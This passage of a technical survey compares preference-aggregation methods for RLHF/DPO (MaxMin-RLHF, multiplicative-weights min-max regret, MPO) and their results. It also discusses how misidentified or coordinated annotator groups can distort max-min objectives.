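| Informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |

Compared with the single reward at 10:1, MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority by 10 to 15 points without hurting the majority. With only 50 prompts, each figure could easily be off by 10 points, but the pattern is the same for all three pairs. The larger problem is that MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from evenly split groups, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward at 1:1, which it beat by 1 to 8 points. These results therefore don't show how well it would protect a minority that supplied a tenth as much data.

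*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF performs worse when groups supply very different amounts of data. A small group's reward is the hardest to estimate, and max-min may rely on it most. The paper proposes learning features that the groups share, so that data from large groups improves the reward estimates for small ones.

### Multiplicative weights on regret

Chidambaram and colleagues start from EM-DPO's policies, the rewards these imply and the responsibilities $\gamma_{ik}$. Their algorithm gives each type a weight $w_k$, equal at first, and then repeats three steps:

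1. Give annotator $i$ the weight $\sum_k w_k \gamma_{ik}$, and train the shared policy on a few batches with the weighted DPO loss.
2. Estimate each type's regret under the new policy.
3. Set $w_k$ in proportion to $e^{\eta R_k}$, where $R_k$ is the type's regret and $\eta$ is now a learning rate.

Annotators who probably belong to a neglected type thus count more in the next round. This substitute for minimising regret directly takes less computation, because the direct method would require generating new answers and scoring them under all $K$ policies at every step.

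The table shows the largest regret of any type in two simulated datasets, one based on national polls and the other on personality traits.

| Method | Poll data | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The method cut the worst regret by 46% on the polls and by 17% on the personality data, compared with ordinary DPO. On the polls, every type but one had zero regret. On the personality data, the second-worst type's regret rose from 1.46 under ordinary DPO to 1.74.

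Like EM-DPO's reward margins, these figures grow when the policies become more confident. It's also unclear how much the weights contributed. With the reported learning rate of 0.01, the published update would give a type with a regret of 3 only 3% more weight than a type with zero regret. If the weights accumulated over rounds, as multiplicative weights normally do, 20 rounds at that regret would still give it only 82% more.

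A third version of the algorithm needs no further training. It keeps the types' policies and chooses one at random for each reply, with probabilities that minimise the largest regret. In the worked example, type A's policy gives the detailed answer and type B's gives the short one. Choosing type A's policy with probability 9/11 gives both types an average regret of 1.64, whereas always giving the detailed answer leads to a largest regret of 2. But a user may still get the answer they like least on any particular reply.

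### Mixing finished policies

MPO also reuses finished policies but multiplies their probabilities. For fixed weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one, the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_k \lambda_k r_k/\beta}$. DPO's formula expresses each reward in terms of the policy trained on it, and substituting it gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \prod_{k} \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

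If one policy gives the detailed answer 90% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time, the mixed policy with equal weights gives it 60% of the time. If one policy almost never gives an answer, the mixed policy rarely gives it either, whereas choosing one of the two policies at random could still produce it whenever the other was chosen.

Developers can set the weights themselves. For its version of max-min, MPO finds the weights that minimise

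$$\mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The sum equals 1 if the policies are identical and is smaller the less they overlap. MPO estimates the sum from sampled answers and adjusts the weights step by step, without reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO with three policies, one trained for each of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the three policies. The table shows win rates against the reference model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

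| KL penalty $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

MPO has the highest minimum at both settings. With the weaker penalty, though, it still lost to the reference model on helpfulness, and Reward Soups did better on average. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is also uneven, because that method used three public reward models while MPO's policies were trained on the preference data. Wang and colleagues assumed the groups were known and left hidden preferences to future work. MPO also has to keep every policy in memory.

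### When the inferred types are wrong

All these methods take the types as given, but EM can produce types that don't exist, miss real ones or pick up groups that want to manipulate the policy. Suppose that 1% of annotators answer carelessly and EM fits a separate type to them, with rewards of 0 for the detailed and balanced answers and 1 for the short one. In the worked example, max-min then favours the short answer, which 70% of people like least, while the average and min-max regret still favour the detailed answer. The max-min result also depends on an arbitrary constant, since adding 10 to all of the careless type's fitted rewards would remove its influence.

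*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes the same weakness for individuals, since one person with zero welfare makes both the minimum and the Nash product zero, regardless of everyone else's welfare. EM-DPO's personality test may include a spurious type, because the simulation had three personalities but the algorithm divided users into four types.

Min-max regret is more exposed to deliberate manipulation than averaging across types. Suppose 3% of annotators agree to always pick the short answer. A larger reward gap always fits such consistent choices better, so training can keep increasing the gap until training ends or a penalty on large rewards prevents further growth. If the gap reaches 20, the detailed and balanced answers each have a regret of 20 for this type, while the short answer's largest regret is 9, so min-max regret favours the short answer. Averaging would favour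 it only if the gap exceeded about 184, because this type makes up only 3% of annotators.

A developer could ignore types below a minimum share, but this would also exclude genuine minorities below that share. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to coordinated groups as an unsolved problem. An and Du also ask who should choose the aggregation rule and how others could contest the choice.

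If EM misses a minority and merges it into a larger type, max-min and min-max regret do not protect it. The mistake harms the average less, because the minority's choices still affect the larger type's reward, though not always in proportion to how much the minority cares. The average also tolerates errors in the estimated shares. In the worked example, it favours the detailed answer as long as type B makes up less than 82% of the population.

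### When separate policies avoid the choice

Developers can avoid choosing a welfare function if they can tell which type each user belongs to and give each type its own policy. This works best when one user's answers don't affect other users, the developer can maintain several policies, and users make enough choices to reveal their types. In the worked example, one choice could be enough. Type A picks the short answer over the detailed one only about once in 8,000 comparisons, so a user who picks it is almost certainly type B. When types differ less, the developer needs more choices from each user.

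New users haven't made any choices, so they need a default policy. A developer could start from each type's share of the population and update these shares as the user makes choices, always maximising that user's expected reward. The developer could do this with MPO's formula by using the user's responsibilities as the weights $\lambda_k$. This still averages rewards across types, but the weights describe uncertainty about one person, and the conflict between types matters less as the developer learns that person's type.

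Some decisions need one answer for everyone, such as how to write a summary that a group will read or whether a forum should remove a post. Shirali and colleagues add cases where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A developer might then use a separate policy for each type to set length and tone, but a shared policy for safety, and would need a welfare function only for the shared policy.
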